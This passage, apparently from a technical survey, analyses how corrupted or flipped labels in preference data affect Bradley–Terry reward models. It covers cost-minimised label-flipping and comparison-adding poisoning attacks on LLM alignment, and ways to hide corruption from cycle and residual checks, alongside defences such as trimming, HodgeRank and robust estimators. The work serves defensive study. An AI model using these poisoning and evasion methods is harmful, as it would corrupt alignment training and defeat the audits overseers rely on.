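Features in special positions can greatly reduce the number of false comparisons that can be tolerated. If each of the 160,000 comparisons varied just one feature, spread evenly across features, each feature would have about 39 comparisons. Corrupting 20 of those would make its weight unidentifiable. Both datasets have a design covariance of full rank, so rank alone doesn't determine how much corruption the data can tolerate.

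Statisticians had already found the same count in linear regression. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of observations that an attacker must alter to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-estimators in Linear Models*, cite Müller's earlier proof that, when the attacker can alter only the responses, the breakdown point is at most

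⌊(N − m + 1)/2⌋ / N

for any estimator that adjusts correctly when a linear function is added to the responses. The link to comparisons is direct, because the log-odds of an exact probability equal θ·z, which turns the Bradley–Terry model into linear regression. Mizera and Müller show that some estimators reach this bound, including maximum likelihood with heavy-tailed Cauchy errors. However, the Cauchy loss can have several local minima, and only the global minimum has the guarantee.

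General position is fragile protection, because a tiny nonzero value of z·v counts the same as a large one. In the earlier example, 96 comparisons varied only the first feature and four varied only the second. The 96 lie in one hyperplane, so two corrupted comparisons are enough to make the second weight unidentifiable. If the second feature also varied in the 96 comparisons, by different small amounts averaging 0.01 in size, the largest number of vectors in one hyperplane would fall from 96 to 4, and the number of corruptions needed would rise from 2 to 48.

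In practice, little has changed. A rival whose second weight is too high by 1 typically changes the predicted probability in each of those 96 comparisons by about 0.0025. To detect a difference that small, we would need about 40,000 labels just to reduce the standard error to the same size.

Another result by Mizera and Müller takes these magnitudes into account. For estimators such as least absolute deviations (L1 regression), the attacker needs a set of comparisons whose values of |z·v| add up to at least half the total for some v. In the modified example, three comparisons are enough, whereas the simple count gives 48. There are no longer any exact sparse cuts, but a weak direction, where z·v is small for nearly all comparisons, has much the same effect.

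In ordinary regression with an intercept, L1 estimates can tolerate at most about a quarter of the responses being false. Mizera and Müller credit this limit to *Leverage and breakdown in L1 regression* (Morgenthaler and Ellis, 1992). The limit doesn't carry over to comparisons, because difference vectors have no intercept. With one feature and differences of equal size, L1 regression tolerates nearly half of the comparisons being false.

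### When each comparison has one label

Preference data usually provide one label per comparison, not a probability. A single label can't rule out any finite weights, because either outcome is possible under all of them. The majority rule therefore describes an ideal case, which real preference data approach only if annotators judge each pair many times or if many comparisons have nearly the same difference vector.

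*Designs with High Breakdown Point in Nonlinear Models*, by Müller and Schäfer, reports that the hyperplane count also determines a lower bound on the breakdown point in many generalised linear models, when the estimator leaves out the least likely observations. The paper shows that this connection fails for some nonlinear models. Binary labels cause a separate difficulty. Christmann's 1994 paper, *Least median of weighted squares in logistic regression with large strata*, proved that no estimator for logistic regression with single binary labels has a high breakdown point, under a weak condition. With many repeated labels at each design point, a breakdown point of about one half is possible.

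An attacker can make the data separable, so that no finite weights fit best. The number of flips this takes follows from the definitions. Each direction v has a count of the comparisons in which the recorded winner has the lower value of v·φ, and the number needed is the smallest count over all directions that affect at least one comparison. For example, annotators might compare a longer response with a shorter one 100 times, always with the same difference in length, and prefer the longer one 90 times. Flipping the other ten results makes the best-fitting weight on length infinite, whereas bringing it to zero takes 40 flips.

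The infinite weight still ranks the longer response first, so this kind of breakdown can be less harmful than losing the preference. But it makes every fitted probability 0 or 1, and even with regularisation the reward model becomes much too confident.

### Choosing the cheapest flips

An attacker who can get the same result with fewer flips will do so. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reduce the number of flips in an existing attack while preserving its effect. With fixed features, flipped labels affect the fit only through the sum of their difference vectors. If the data contain comparisons with difference vectors z = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), flipping one label for (1, 1) has the same effect as flipping one for each of the other two.

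Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker change label probabilities continuously, which turns the search into a linear program. Let δ list the planned changes in probability, one for each of the N comparisons. The matrix P projects this list onto the patterns that z·v can produce, and the part of δ that P removes has no effect on the fit. The minimum total change is at least

|Pδ|² / max|Pδ|,

where the denominator is the largest entry of Pδ in absolute value. When comparisons far outnumber features, P removes most of a typical δ, so large savings may be possible. In simulations, savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

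Kusaka and colleagues then reduced an attack that makes language models write longer responses by flipping 5% of labels. They trained the full models with DPO, so the fixed-feature theory applied only approximately. The table shows their results on HH-RLHF.

| Model | Features | Reduction in flips | Increase in length, full attack | Increase in length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 30% | 55% | 27% |
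| Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 20% | 163% | 127% |

The reduced attacks lost between a fifth and half of their effect, so the savings in flips are smaller than they look. A fairer test would compare each reduced attack with an unoptimised attack that uses the same number of flips. On the smaller PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the method used 8% to 13% fewer flips with little or no loss of effect. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset with fewer comparisons than features.

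Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed target reward function, adding features never lowers the minimum cost. They suggest that more features make a model more robust to flips, but this applies to an attacker who must reproduce one particular reward function. An attacker who wants to change a single reward gap may find that easier with more features, because extra features never lower the resistance of a contrast and often raise it.

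### Adding comparisons

An attacker who adds comparisons can choose their difference vectors as well as their labels. In *Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) prove that adding a fixed number of observations can't push a finite estimate to infinity. They also show that two added observations per slope are enough to shrink all the slopes to almost zero, however large the dataset is.

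The same argument works for comparisons. Suppose that for each feature k we add two comparisons with opposite labels, each between items that differ only in that feature, by a huge amount A. Each pair of comparisons adds at least A|θ_k| to the loss. Setting all weights to zero gives a total loss of (N + 2d) log 2, so no best-fitting weight can exceed (N + 2d)(log 2)/A in size. As A grows, all the best-fitting weights shrink to zero.

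Croux and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a medical dataset of 39 observations, where the estimated slopes were 5.22 and 4.63. One mislabelled observation, placed far enough from the rest, drove both slopes towards zero and reduced classification accuracy to nearly 50%. This failure is harder to notice than exploding estimates because standard errors grow when estimates explode, but not when estimates shrink to zero.

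*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a language model adopt a target behaviour. It assumes that, for any vector z, the attacker can find two responses whose features differ by z. When the reward model is used without a penalty for departing from the original language model, the bounds on the number of added comparisons depend on the size and covariance of the existing data.

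Their analysis uses the function x/(1 + e^x), whose maximum is about 0.28. Let ω be the target weights and g† the gradient of the existing loss at ω. An added comparison whose winner-minus-loser vector is z changes the gradient by −z/(1 + e^(z·ω)), and the added changes must cancel g†. Each one reduces the gradient's dot product with ω by x/(1 + e^x), where x = z·ω, so by at most about 0.28. The attacker therefore needs at least ω·g†/0.28 added comparisons.

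In the example with 96 and 4 comparisons, raising the second weight from zero to log 3 takes four added comparisons or one flip. Raising the first weight by the same amount takes 95 additions or 24 flips. Fewer flips are needed because each one also removes an honest label.

Erasing a preference can take far fewer added comparisons than creating one, because ω·g† is zero when the target weights are zero. In the 90–10 example, one added comparison with a length difference 80 times as large as the others reduces the weight to zero. If added differences can be at most twice as large as the others, it takes 40 comparisons. Limits on the norm of feature vectors, which many theorems include as a technical assumption, are therefore an important defence against added comparisons. Limiting each response's feature vector to a norm of at most 1 also conflicts with the assumption that the attacker can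 produce any z.

### Robust methods still need coverage

Resistance to corruption depends on coverage, meaning how well the data constrain the contrasts of interest. The limit of 2√K standard errors for K flips makes this explicit. If an attacker flips a share ε of evenly matched comparisons, maximum likelihood moves a contrast a by at most

4√(ε · aᵀΣ⁻¹a),

to first order. The dataset's size has dropped out. With 1% of labels flipped in the 96-and-4 example, the limit is 0.41 for the first weight and 2 for the second.

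*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives methods with provable guarantees when an attacker corrupts a share ε of the comparisons by flipping labels or manipulating features. The methods learn a reward model and a confidence set of plausible rewards, then choose the behaviour that performs best under pessimistic assumptions about which reward in the set is true. The algorithm depends on the coverage assumption. Pessimism discourages a language model from exploiting rewards that the data barely constrain, but it can't recover information missing from the data.

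A learner that chooses its own comparisons can improve coverage as it goes. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context, picks two options and observes which one wins. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) lets an attacker flip up to C results after seeing them. The proposed algorithm fits the weights by maximum likelihood, but gives less weight to comparisons in directions that are still uncertain, where a false label would do the most damage. Over T rounds with d features, its total regret, or shortfall compared with always choosing the best option, is of order

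(d√T + dC)/κ,

apart from logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into probabilities. No algorithm can do better in general. If C stays fixed, the average regret per round goes to zero, but if the attacker flips a fixed share of the results, it doesn't.

Fixed datasets offer no such opportunity, so some defences discard the comparisons that could do the most damage. Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K, which removes the K comparisons with the longest difference vectors before training with DPO. Flipping a label doesn't change the length of the difference vector, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't influence which comparisons are removed. Yang and colleagues' bound holds for every set of up to K flips and separates the error caused by flips that survive trimming from the error caused by losing honest data.

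The bound on the change in the weights is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the design covariance of the remaining comparisons, so it is very loose in high dimensions. If K is 1% of the comparisons, there are 768 features and every difference vector has length 1, the eigenvalues average 1/768. The smallest is therefore no larger than that, and the calculable version of the bound is at least 92/β, where β is the constant in the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't predict which method will work best against a particular attack. A penalty on large weights increases the bound's denominator but, as usual, adds bias.

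Trimming by length can also remove the only data on a weak direction. If the four rare comparisons in the 96-and-4 example were slightly longer than the others, Trim-K with K = 4 would discard all of them and leave the second weight unconstrained.

Measuring length relative to the spread of the data removes the dependence on units but makes this problem worse. Croux and colleagues use such a rule to discard outlying observations, and in their simulations it kept the estimates almost unbiased after they added 11 mislabelled outliers to 100 observations. If we apply the rule with the ordinary design covariance, the squared distance is 25 for each of the four rare comparisons and about 1 for each of the other 96. The cutoff for two features is 7.4, so the rule would discard all four even if their labels were honest.

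## Can cycles still expose corrupted comparisons?

Trimming by length uses only the difference vectors and ignores who won. The outcomes can also reveal a false record, because honest records must have consistent odds. If soup A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at two to one, then A should beat C at four to one. An analyst can therefore check whether the odds agree around a loop of comparisons. Most preference datasets for reward models have no such loops, but shared features allow a similar check.

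### Splitting the records of a triangle

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) treats comparison data as a flow along the edges of the comparison graph. Each edge carries a number for how strongly the data favour one item over the other, such as the log-odds of one beating the other, estimated from their record. The paper's method, HodgeRank, uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit these numbers, weighting each edge by its number of comparisons. The part of the flow that the score differences leave unexplained is the cyclic part.

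Suppose someone flips three of soup A's eight wins over C, which changes that record from 8–2 to 5–5.

| Pair | Comparisons | Recorded log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | 0.693 | 0.416 | 0.277 |
| B over C | 30 | 0.693 | 0.416 | 0.277 |
| C over A | 10 | 0 | −0.832 | 0.832 |

Score differences always add up to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The recorded log-odds add up to 1.39, so the cyclic part does too. Multiplied by the number of comparisons, the cyclic part is 8.3 on every edge, so the flow into each soup equals the flow out. The cyclic part is therefore orthogonal to every possible set of score differences, and the weighted squared sizes of the score part and the cyclic part add up to that of the data. The cyclic part accounts for 40% of the total.

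Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The scores explain most of the variation in the records when the remainder is small, but no ranking describes the data well when it is large.

In larger graphs, the cyclic part can be divided again into local cycles around triangles and global cycles around longer loops. Suppose four items form a ring in which each beats the next with odds of two to one, and nobody has compared either diagonal pair. The log-odds around the ring add up to 2.77, but the graph contains no triangle, so the whole inconsistency is global. If annotators then compare one diagonal pair, the ring becomes two triangles whose log-odds sums total 2.77, and the inconsistency is local. If annotators compare every pair, the graph has no global cycles.

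If the cycles are mostly local, this suggests that the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the order of items ranked far apart can be trusted. Jiang and colleagues give the example of diners who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

### How much of a false record shows

Leverage determines how much of a change to one record is visible in its residual. By a standard property of least squares, if a record changes by δ, the fitted gap on that edge moves by its leverage times δ, and the rest of δ appears in the residual. The A–C edge has a leverage of 0.4 and its log-odds fell by 1.39, so the fitted gap fell by 0.55 and the other 0.83 stayed in the residual. The A–B edge has a leverage of 0.8, so the same change there would have moved the fitted gap by 1.11 and left only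 0.28 in the residual.

A bridge belongs to no cycle, so a corrupted comparison on it creates no detectable inconsistency. This applies to every edge in a star-shaped design, because each one is a bridge.

The visible part must also be distinguishable from chance variation. In the soup example, the loop sum of 1.39 has a standard error of 0.84, so an honest panel would produce a sum at least that far from zero about one time in ten. In the two-triangle graph with a second bridge, if an attacker reverses ten of the 100 results on the first bridge, the gap across it moves by 0.28. The bridge's record then differs from the rest of the graph by 0.41, with a standard error of 0.37, so chance could also explain this difference. No triangle contains either bridge, so checking only triangles would not detect even a much larger change.

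### Corruption that leaves no cycle

An attacker can also use orthogonality to avoid detection. Suppose the attacker picks a change t_i for each item's score and alters the log-odds of every compared pair (i, j) by t_i − t_j. HodgeRank's scores then change by exactly t, apart from a constant, and the cyclic part stays the same. The earlier attack on five items worked this way, with t equal to 1.25 for the two promoted items and zero for the other three.

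Any corruption is the sum of a part that matches some set of scores and a cyclic part. An auditor who looks for cycles sees only the cyclic part, which doesn't affect the HodgeRank scores. The cyclic part arises when the attacker has altered too few records to imitate a consistent set of scores.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, analyse attackers who want a particular item to come first. They model the attacker and the ranking method as players in a game, and prove that an attacker with complete information can make either HodgeRank or a spectral method produce the chosen ranking. They also design attacks for when the attacker has incomplete information. Their theorem concerns the resulting ranking, but the orthogonality above implies that an attack can also leave the cyclic part unchanged.

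Hiding an attack from every cycle can require many changes, because the attacker must alter every compared pair whose two items' scores shift by different amounts. Promoting one item in a dense graph requires altering all of its many comparisons, while shifting a group of items together requires altering only the comparisons that link the group to the rest of the graph, which are few if the cut is sparse.

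### Inconsistent cycles as a filter

Agarwal and colleagues use cycles to decide which edges to delete. They multiply the odds around a cycle, and the product is 1 if all the records are exact and uncorrupted. Any other product proves that at least one edge in the cycle is false. A product of 1 doesn't prove that the edges are uncorrupted, since false records can be consistent with one another.

The algorithm uses a linear program to give each edge a suspicion value between 0 and 1. The program minimizes the sum of these values, subject to the constraints that the values in every short inconsistent loop add up to at least 1 and that the total at each item stays within a cap. The algorithm then deletes every edge whose value exceeds a threshold and fits scores to the rest. This works on random graphs because a short path of uncorrupted edges connects the two ends of every badly corrupted edge,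 and the path and the edge together form an inconsistent loop.

In simulations with 50 items, Agarwal and colleagues attacked a cut between two halves of the items and corrupted 5% to 25% of each item's edges. The filter's error didn't depend on the corruption rate until it became too large, while the errors of two standard methods grew steadily.

An inconsistent loop doesn't show which of its edges are false. In the five-item example, suppose the attacker alters only the records of item 1 against items 3 and 4. Every inconsistent loop then passes through the two unaltered records of item 2. Deleting either of those makes the remaining data consistent, so a filter that deletes as few edges as possible removes an unaltered record and keeps both altered ones.

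Least absolute deviations, which Jiang and colleagues also consider, has a similar weakness. For the soups, this method assigns the whole inconsistency to the edge with the fewest comparisons, A–C. That is correct here and restores the true gap of 1.39. But the method would also assign the inconsistency to A–C if someone had falsified the A–B record instead.

With a finite number of comparisons, the filter must allow for chance variation, and the tolerance used in the proof is very wide. With 50 items, none more than twice as strong as another, and about 1,565 comparisons per edge, a triangle counts as inconsistent only if its odds multiply to less than 0.22 or more than 4.6. A product of 4 would pass, although it is about 15 standard errors from 1. In practice, a significance test for each loop would catch much more corruption but would also raise some false alarms.

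### From loops to shared features

A short derivation from the definitions extends the idea of a loop to features. Let Z be the matrix whose N rows are the difference vectors. A linear reward model can explain exactly the log-odds of the form Zθ, which make up the column space of Z. The orthogonal complement of that space, which the model can't explain, has dimension N − rank(Z). For listed items, with one record per edge, this dimension is the number of edges minus the number of items plus the number of connected pieces.

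With features, a loop becomes any set of coefficients c_k for which the sum of c_k z_k is zero. The same combination of the recorded log-odds must also be zero, apart from chance. In a graph, every such check is a combination of loops whose coefficients are 1 and −1. With features, the coefficients can be any real numbers, and the comparisons can come from unrelated prompts.

In the earlier example, the tides comparison has z = (1, 0) and the bread comparison has z = (1, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so neither record can be used to check the other. Suppose a third comparison is added, between two responses to a prompt about chess that differ only in the worked example, so z = (0, 1). The tides and chess log-odds must then add up to the bread log-odds, even though the item graph is still three separate edges with no cycle.

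In HH-RLHF, a flipped label fits as perfectly as a correct one if each response has its own score. A model with 4,096 features instead requires the 160,000 comparisons to satisfy at least 155,904 independent constraints, and on average at least 97% of a change to one record would remain in that record's residual.

That figure assumes each record is a measured log-odds, but a single label has infinite log-odds. An auditor has to compare the label with the model's fitted probability instead, and an honest label for the less likely response looks the same as a flipped one. Suppose the model correctly gives one response a 95% chance of winning, and an attacker has flipped a random 1% of all labels. Only about 16% of the labels favouring the other response are false. If the true chance is 99.9%, the share rises to 91%, so this check works best on questions that almost everyone answers the same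 way.

Corruption can also be undetectable from the residuals if it lies in the column space of Z. If an attacker changes every log-odds by v·z for some vector v, the weights move by v and the residuals don't change. For example, an attacker could favour the longer response in every comparison, in proportion to the difference in length. The data would then look as if the annotators preferred longer responses.

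Such an attack needs the fewest flips in a weak direction, where few comparisons vary. In the 96-and-4 example, flipping two labels makes all four labels on the second feature agree, so the corrupted data look more consistent than the original data.

### Residuals that are not cycles

In a feature model, a residual need not come from a cycle. Every difference vector is the difference between two items' features, so separate scores for each item could explain anything the features explain. The records therefore split into three orthogonal parts: what the features explain, what only separate scores can explain, and the cyclic part. This split also follows from a short derivation.

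To see all three, suppose A beats B in 24 of 30 comparisons, B and C split 15–15, and A and C split 5–5. The only feature is again salt (2, 1 and 0 grams per litre).

| Pair | Recorded log-odds | Explained by salt | Explained only by separate scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.416 | 0.693 | 0.277 |
| B over C | 0 | 0.416 | −0.693 | 0.277 |
| C over A | 0 | −0.832 | 0 | 0.832 |

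The salt model's residual is the sum of the last two columns. If the tasters dislike something in soup B other than its salt content, the first of these columns reflects a real preference that the model leaves out. No set of scores for the soups, whether based on salt or not, can account for the second column.

With one comparison per prompt, the item graph has no loops, so the cyclic part of the residual is always zero. Separate scores for the items could then explain the whole residual, and we can't tell from the data whether a label is false or a feature is missing.

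The division into local and global cycles doesn't carry over either, because it needs triangles. It still applies within a prompt if annotators have compared three or more responses with one another. Across prompts, an analyst could call a check local when its comparisons lie close together in feature space, but which checks counted as local would depend on the units of the features.

### Finer features reveal more cycles

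Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, make a similar split in the training loss. In their setting, each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, and p̄ is the average chance, over all annotators, that one response beats another. The reward is g(φ(x, y)), where g can be any function, so responses with identical features must receive the same reward. Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs that have the same features as the pair in question. The excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a predictor who knows p̄ exactly, is then

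E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(reward gap))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting the second probability when the first is true. The first term is the embedding loss, caused by merging responses that annotators distinguish. The second term is the agreement cost, caused by preferences that no reward can reproduce. The split is exact because all pairs with the same features have the same reward gap, so the second term can use the average of p̄ over those pairs.

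Their example has one prompt and three responses, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. If the model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish the first and third responses, so it must predict that the first beats the third with probability 1/2, when the true probability is 1/3. If it uses both features, all three responses are distinct, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. No rewards can match them, because log-odds computed from rewards always add up to zero around a loop.

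If pairs are drawn uniformly and the reward fits as well as possible, the definitions give an excess loss of 0.038 with either one feature or two. This is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for rewards whose predicted probabilities are no more extreme than p̃:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P.

e is the average squared difference between p̄ and p̃. P is the chance that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least 1/2 + δ according to p̃, with each cycle weighted by the smallest p̃(1−p̃) among its three pairs. ℓ is the log-odds of 1/2 + δ. The cycle term arises because the errors in the three reward gaps must add up to the loop sum, and the curvature of the loss sets a minimum penalty for errors of a given size.

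In the three-response example with δ = 1/6, the lower bound is 0.037 with one feature, which is almost the true value, but only 0.012 with two. Dong and colleagues also derive an upper bound by projecting the log-odds onto differences between rewards, much as HodgeRank does. They show that the lowest agreement cost is at most one-eighth of the mean squared residual, which is 0.040 in the example with two features.

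If each representation keeps all the distinctions of the previous one and adds more, e can never rise and the proven lower bound on P can never fall, although P itself might.

The experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot replies). Pretrained sentence encoders turned the texts into features. Items with the same representation were then grouped, and one score was fitted per group. As the dimension of the representation increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three real datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

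An argument that isn't in the paper shows that the trade-off alone can't produce that minimum. If a finer representation keeps every distinction of a coarser one, g can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest achievable excess loss is no higher with the finer one. An increase must have another cause, such as incomplete fitting. The DPO tests kept the language model fixed instead of refitting it for each representation. The experiments better support a narrower claim, that finer features turn some of the embedding loss into visible cycles.

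The theory also relies on responses having exactly the same features. Real-valued features rarely match exactly, and an unrestricted g could separate all the responses using a single number. A linear reward model is much more limited and can distinguish two responses but still be unable to give them the rewards that fit best, as the salt model shows.

Dong and colleagues also studied training in rounds that each fit a reward and then shift the responses towards those with high rewards. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall. The process settles only when the reward is the same for every response in the data. The total excess loss increased over ten rounds on synthetic data.

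### Honest data have residuals too

Agarwal and colleagues' filter can treat a cycle as proof of corruption only because they assume that all honest records follow one Bradley–Terry model. Real annotators need not share one set of scores. Suppose a third of them rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Each annotator is consistent, but together they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. Jiang and colleagues point out that even one person can produce a cycle by judging on several criteria.

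Log-odds can fail to sum to zero around a loop even when annotators don't disagree about the order. Suppose half of them follow a Bradley–Terry model in which A scores 2 above B and B scores 2 above C, while the other half answer at random. The combined log-odds are 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.05 for A over C. The loop sum is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55, although nobody prefers C to A and nobody has tampered with the data.

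More comparisons reduce the random error in a loop sum but don't remove this kind of inconsistency. Annotator identities help more, because they let an analyst fit each group of annotators separately. If a cycle disappears in the separate fits, disagreement between the groups is the likely cause. If adding a feature shrinks the residuals, the old features were probably incomplete. But an added feature can also fit a systematic attack, such as one that always favours longer answers. When a comparison has a large residual, asking for fresh labels is therefore better than deleting it automatically.

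### Models that keep a cyclic term

Some models estimate cycles instead of treating them as errors. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, model the log-odds of i over j as

s_i − s_j + c_ij + β·x_ij,

where s holds the scores, c is a cyclic flow and x_ij describes the pair. Features of single items can't produce cycles, as Okahara and colleagues note. Features of pairs can, as home advantage did in the example of three teams. Including the order in which an annotator saw two responses could therefore explain a cycle that would otherwise look suspicious.

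The cyclic flow has (n−1)(n−2)/2 free dimensions. For the 1,076 tennis players in the earlier simulation, that is 577,275 dimensions, compared with 124,005 matches. Okahara and colleagues therefore use a prior that shrinks the cyclic flow strongly towards zero unless the data support it. In two datasets on animal dominance, their model separated the cycles that the pair features explained from the rest and gave an uncertainty for each.

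They also warn that, with win–loss data, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit doesn't give exactly the same scores as the Hodge decomposition. For the soups with three flipped labels, the difference is tiny. Neighbouring soups are 0.412 apart under maximum likelihood and 0.416 apart under HodgeRank.

For language models, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, propose the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. It gives each response a reward r and a short vector v of length 1, and sets the log-odds of response i over j to

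r_i − r_j + v_iᵀWv_j.

The last term can represent cycles. Swapping the responses reverses its sign because the matrix W is skew-symmetric. The general preference model has only a term like this one, without a separate reward. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of several responses.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model, best version | Hybrid, best version |
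|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

These gains are weak evidence that the cyclic term captures real cycles, because small design changes had effects of similar size. In the Llama version with four cyclic dimensions, removing the requirement that v have length 1 raised the average from 70.67% to 71.25%, above every full version. Synthetic data gave clearer support, as the hybrid model learned faster and more accurately than the general preference model when three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all.

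The cyclic term can also contain part of the ordinary ranking. If the vectors v have average m, then response i gains v_iᵀWm on average over its opponents, which acts as an extra score for i. The ranking and the cyclic term are fully separate only if m is zero. Huang and colleagues measured m at about (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model and acknowledge that the cyclic term may have absorbed some of the ranking.

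A flexible cyclic term also weakens the check for corruption, because it can fit false labels that would otherwise leave residuals. If v is a linear function of 4,096 features and nothing else restricts the term, the term has 4,096 × 4,095/2 free weights, or about 8.4 million. HH-RLHF has only 160,000 comparisons, so the term could typically fit every label, including the false ones. The best hybrid models in the table use only two cyclic dimensions, which limits their ability to fit false labels.

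## Do stars, trees or optimised designs leave fewer weak directions?

Some common designs have no cycles to check. In a star, annotators compare each item only with a single anchor, yet the scores are almost as precise as in a design that compares all pairs.

### One anchor for every item

Suppose we have 11 evenly matched items and 1,100 comparisons to make. A star compares each of the other ten items with the anchor m = 110 times. Current between two of these ten items must pass through the anchor, so their effective resistance is 1/m + 1/m = 2/m. If we instead spread the comparisons evenly over all 55 pairs, each pair gets 20 comparisons and has an effective resistance of 2/(11 × 20) = 1/m.

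| | Star | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance between two ordinary items | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Standard error of their gap | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Independent loops | 0 | 45 |
| False records needed to make an item's score ambiguous | 1 | 5 |
| Flips needed to raise an item's odds against all others to 3:2 | 11 | 20 |

Shah and colleagues find the same factor of two in the spectral gap of L/N, which is 1/(n−1) for a star and 2/(n−1) for all pairs. The mean squared error per item is of order n/N for both, and no other design improves on that by more than a constant factor. For a chain, a ring or two dense groups joined by one edge, the worst-case error is at least of order n²/N. An expander, which is a sparse graph with no sparse cut, can match the star's rate with a fixed number of opponents per item and, unlike a star, can have many loops.

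The factor of two applies when the anchor is about as good as the other items. If the anchor's score is 3 higher, it wins about 95% of its comparisons, so each one gives little information. The variance of the estimated score gap between two other items is then about ten times as large as when all pairs are compared.

When the attacker flips individual labels, the star is again about twice as vulnerable. Reversing 11 results changes an item's record against the anchor from 55–55 to 66–44, which raises its score relative to every other item. With all pairs, the same effect takes 20 reversals, two in each of the item's ten records. Neither attack creates a cycle, but the all-pairs attacker has to spread the flips evenly to avoid one, while no set of flips in a star can create one. A shared bias against the anchor does less harm, because it shifts every item's gap to the anchor by the same amount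 and doesn't change the ranking of the other items.

### The same star with features

Let φ₀ be the anchor's feature vector, and let μ and Cov(φ) be the mean and covariance of the other options' features. A short derivation, which is not a published theorem, gives the design covariances:

star: Cov(φ) + (μ − φ₀)(μ − φ₀)ᵀ

random pairs: 2 Cov(φ)

The factor of two therefore still holds as an upper limit when comparisons are evenly matched, so the resistance of any contrast in the star is at most twice its resistance with random pairs. The star's extra term adds weight only along the line from the anchor to the mean. If the options hardly vary in some other direction, that direction is weak under both designs.

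The extra term can appear to fix a weak direction. Suppose one response in a hundred cites a source. Two randomly paired responses then differ in whether they cite a source about 2% of the time. In a star, the figure is 1% if the anchor has no citation and 99% if it has one. With a citing anchor, the data seem to determine the citation weight very well.

But nearly all these comparisons involve the same difference from the same anchor. If annotators dislike the anchor for a reason the features don't record, and this lowers its score by 0.5, the fitted citation weight also falls by about 0.5. Adding a feature that marks the anchor guards against this. The citation weight then depends on the 1% of responses that also cite a source, and the star's resistance is exactly twice that of random pairs in every direction. An unusual anchor adds real information about a weak direction only if its features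 explain everything that annotators like or dislike about it.

### A separate anchor for each prompt

A single global anchor would require annotators to compare answers to different prompts. Reward-model datasets more often have a separate anchor for each prompt, like the small stars in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*.

If each anchor is a random response to its own prompt, the star does as well on average as random same-prompt pairs. Both designs compare two random responses to the same prompt, so their expected design covariance is the same. With separate scores for each response, the star's resistance within a prompt would still be twice as high, but with shared features, comparisons on other prompts compensate. The result changes if all the anchors come from one baseline model. If that model writes unusually short answers, for example, the design puts more weight on length,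 and the fitted length coefficient can also reflect anything else annotators dislike about the baseline.

Evaluations also use baseline responses as anchors. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two kinds of preference data, one from independently written responses and the other from a tree of responses that share their openings. They tuned a language model with each kind of reward model, then compared the two tuned models with the untuned one and with each other, so the three comparisons form a cycle. The fourth column shows what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for the direct comparison between the tuned models, given their results against the untuned one.

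| Task | Tree beats baseline | Independent beats baseline | Tree beats independent, predicted | Tree beats independent, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 78% | 72% | 58% | 74% |
| Mathematics (GSM-8K) | 65% | 57% | 58% | 63% |
| Dialogue summaries (DialogSum) | 66% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The prediction is exact for summaries and far too low for conversation. An evaluation with only the two baseline comparisons would have greatly underestimated the difference between the tuned models on conversation, and no one could have detected the error from its data. Chance, an inconsistent judge or gaps that vary between prompts could each contribute to the mismatch.

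### Trees of responses

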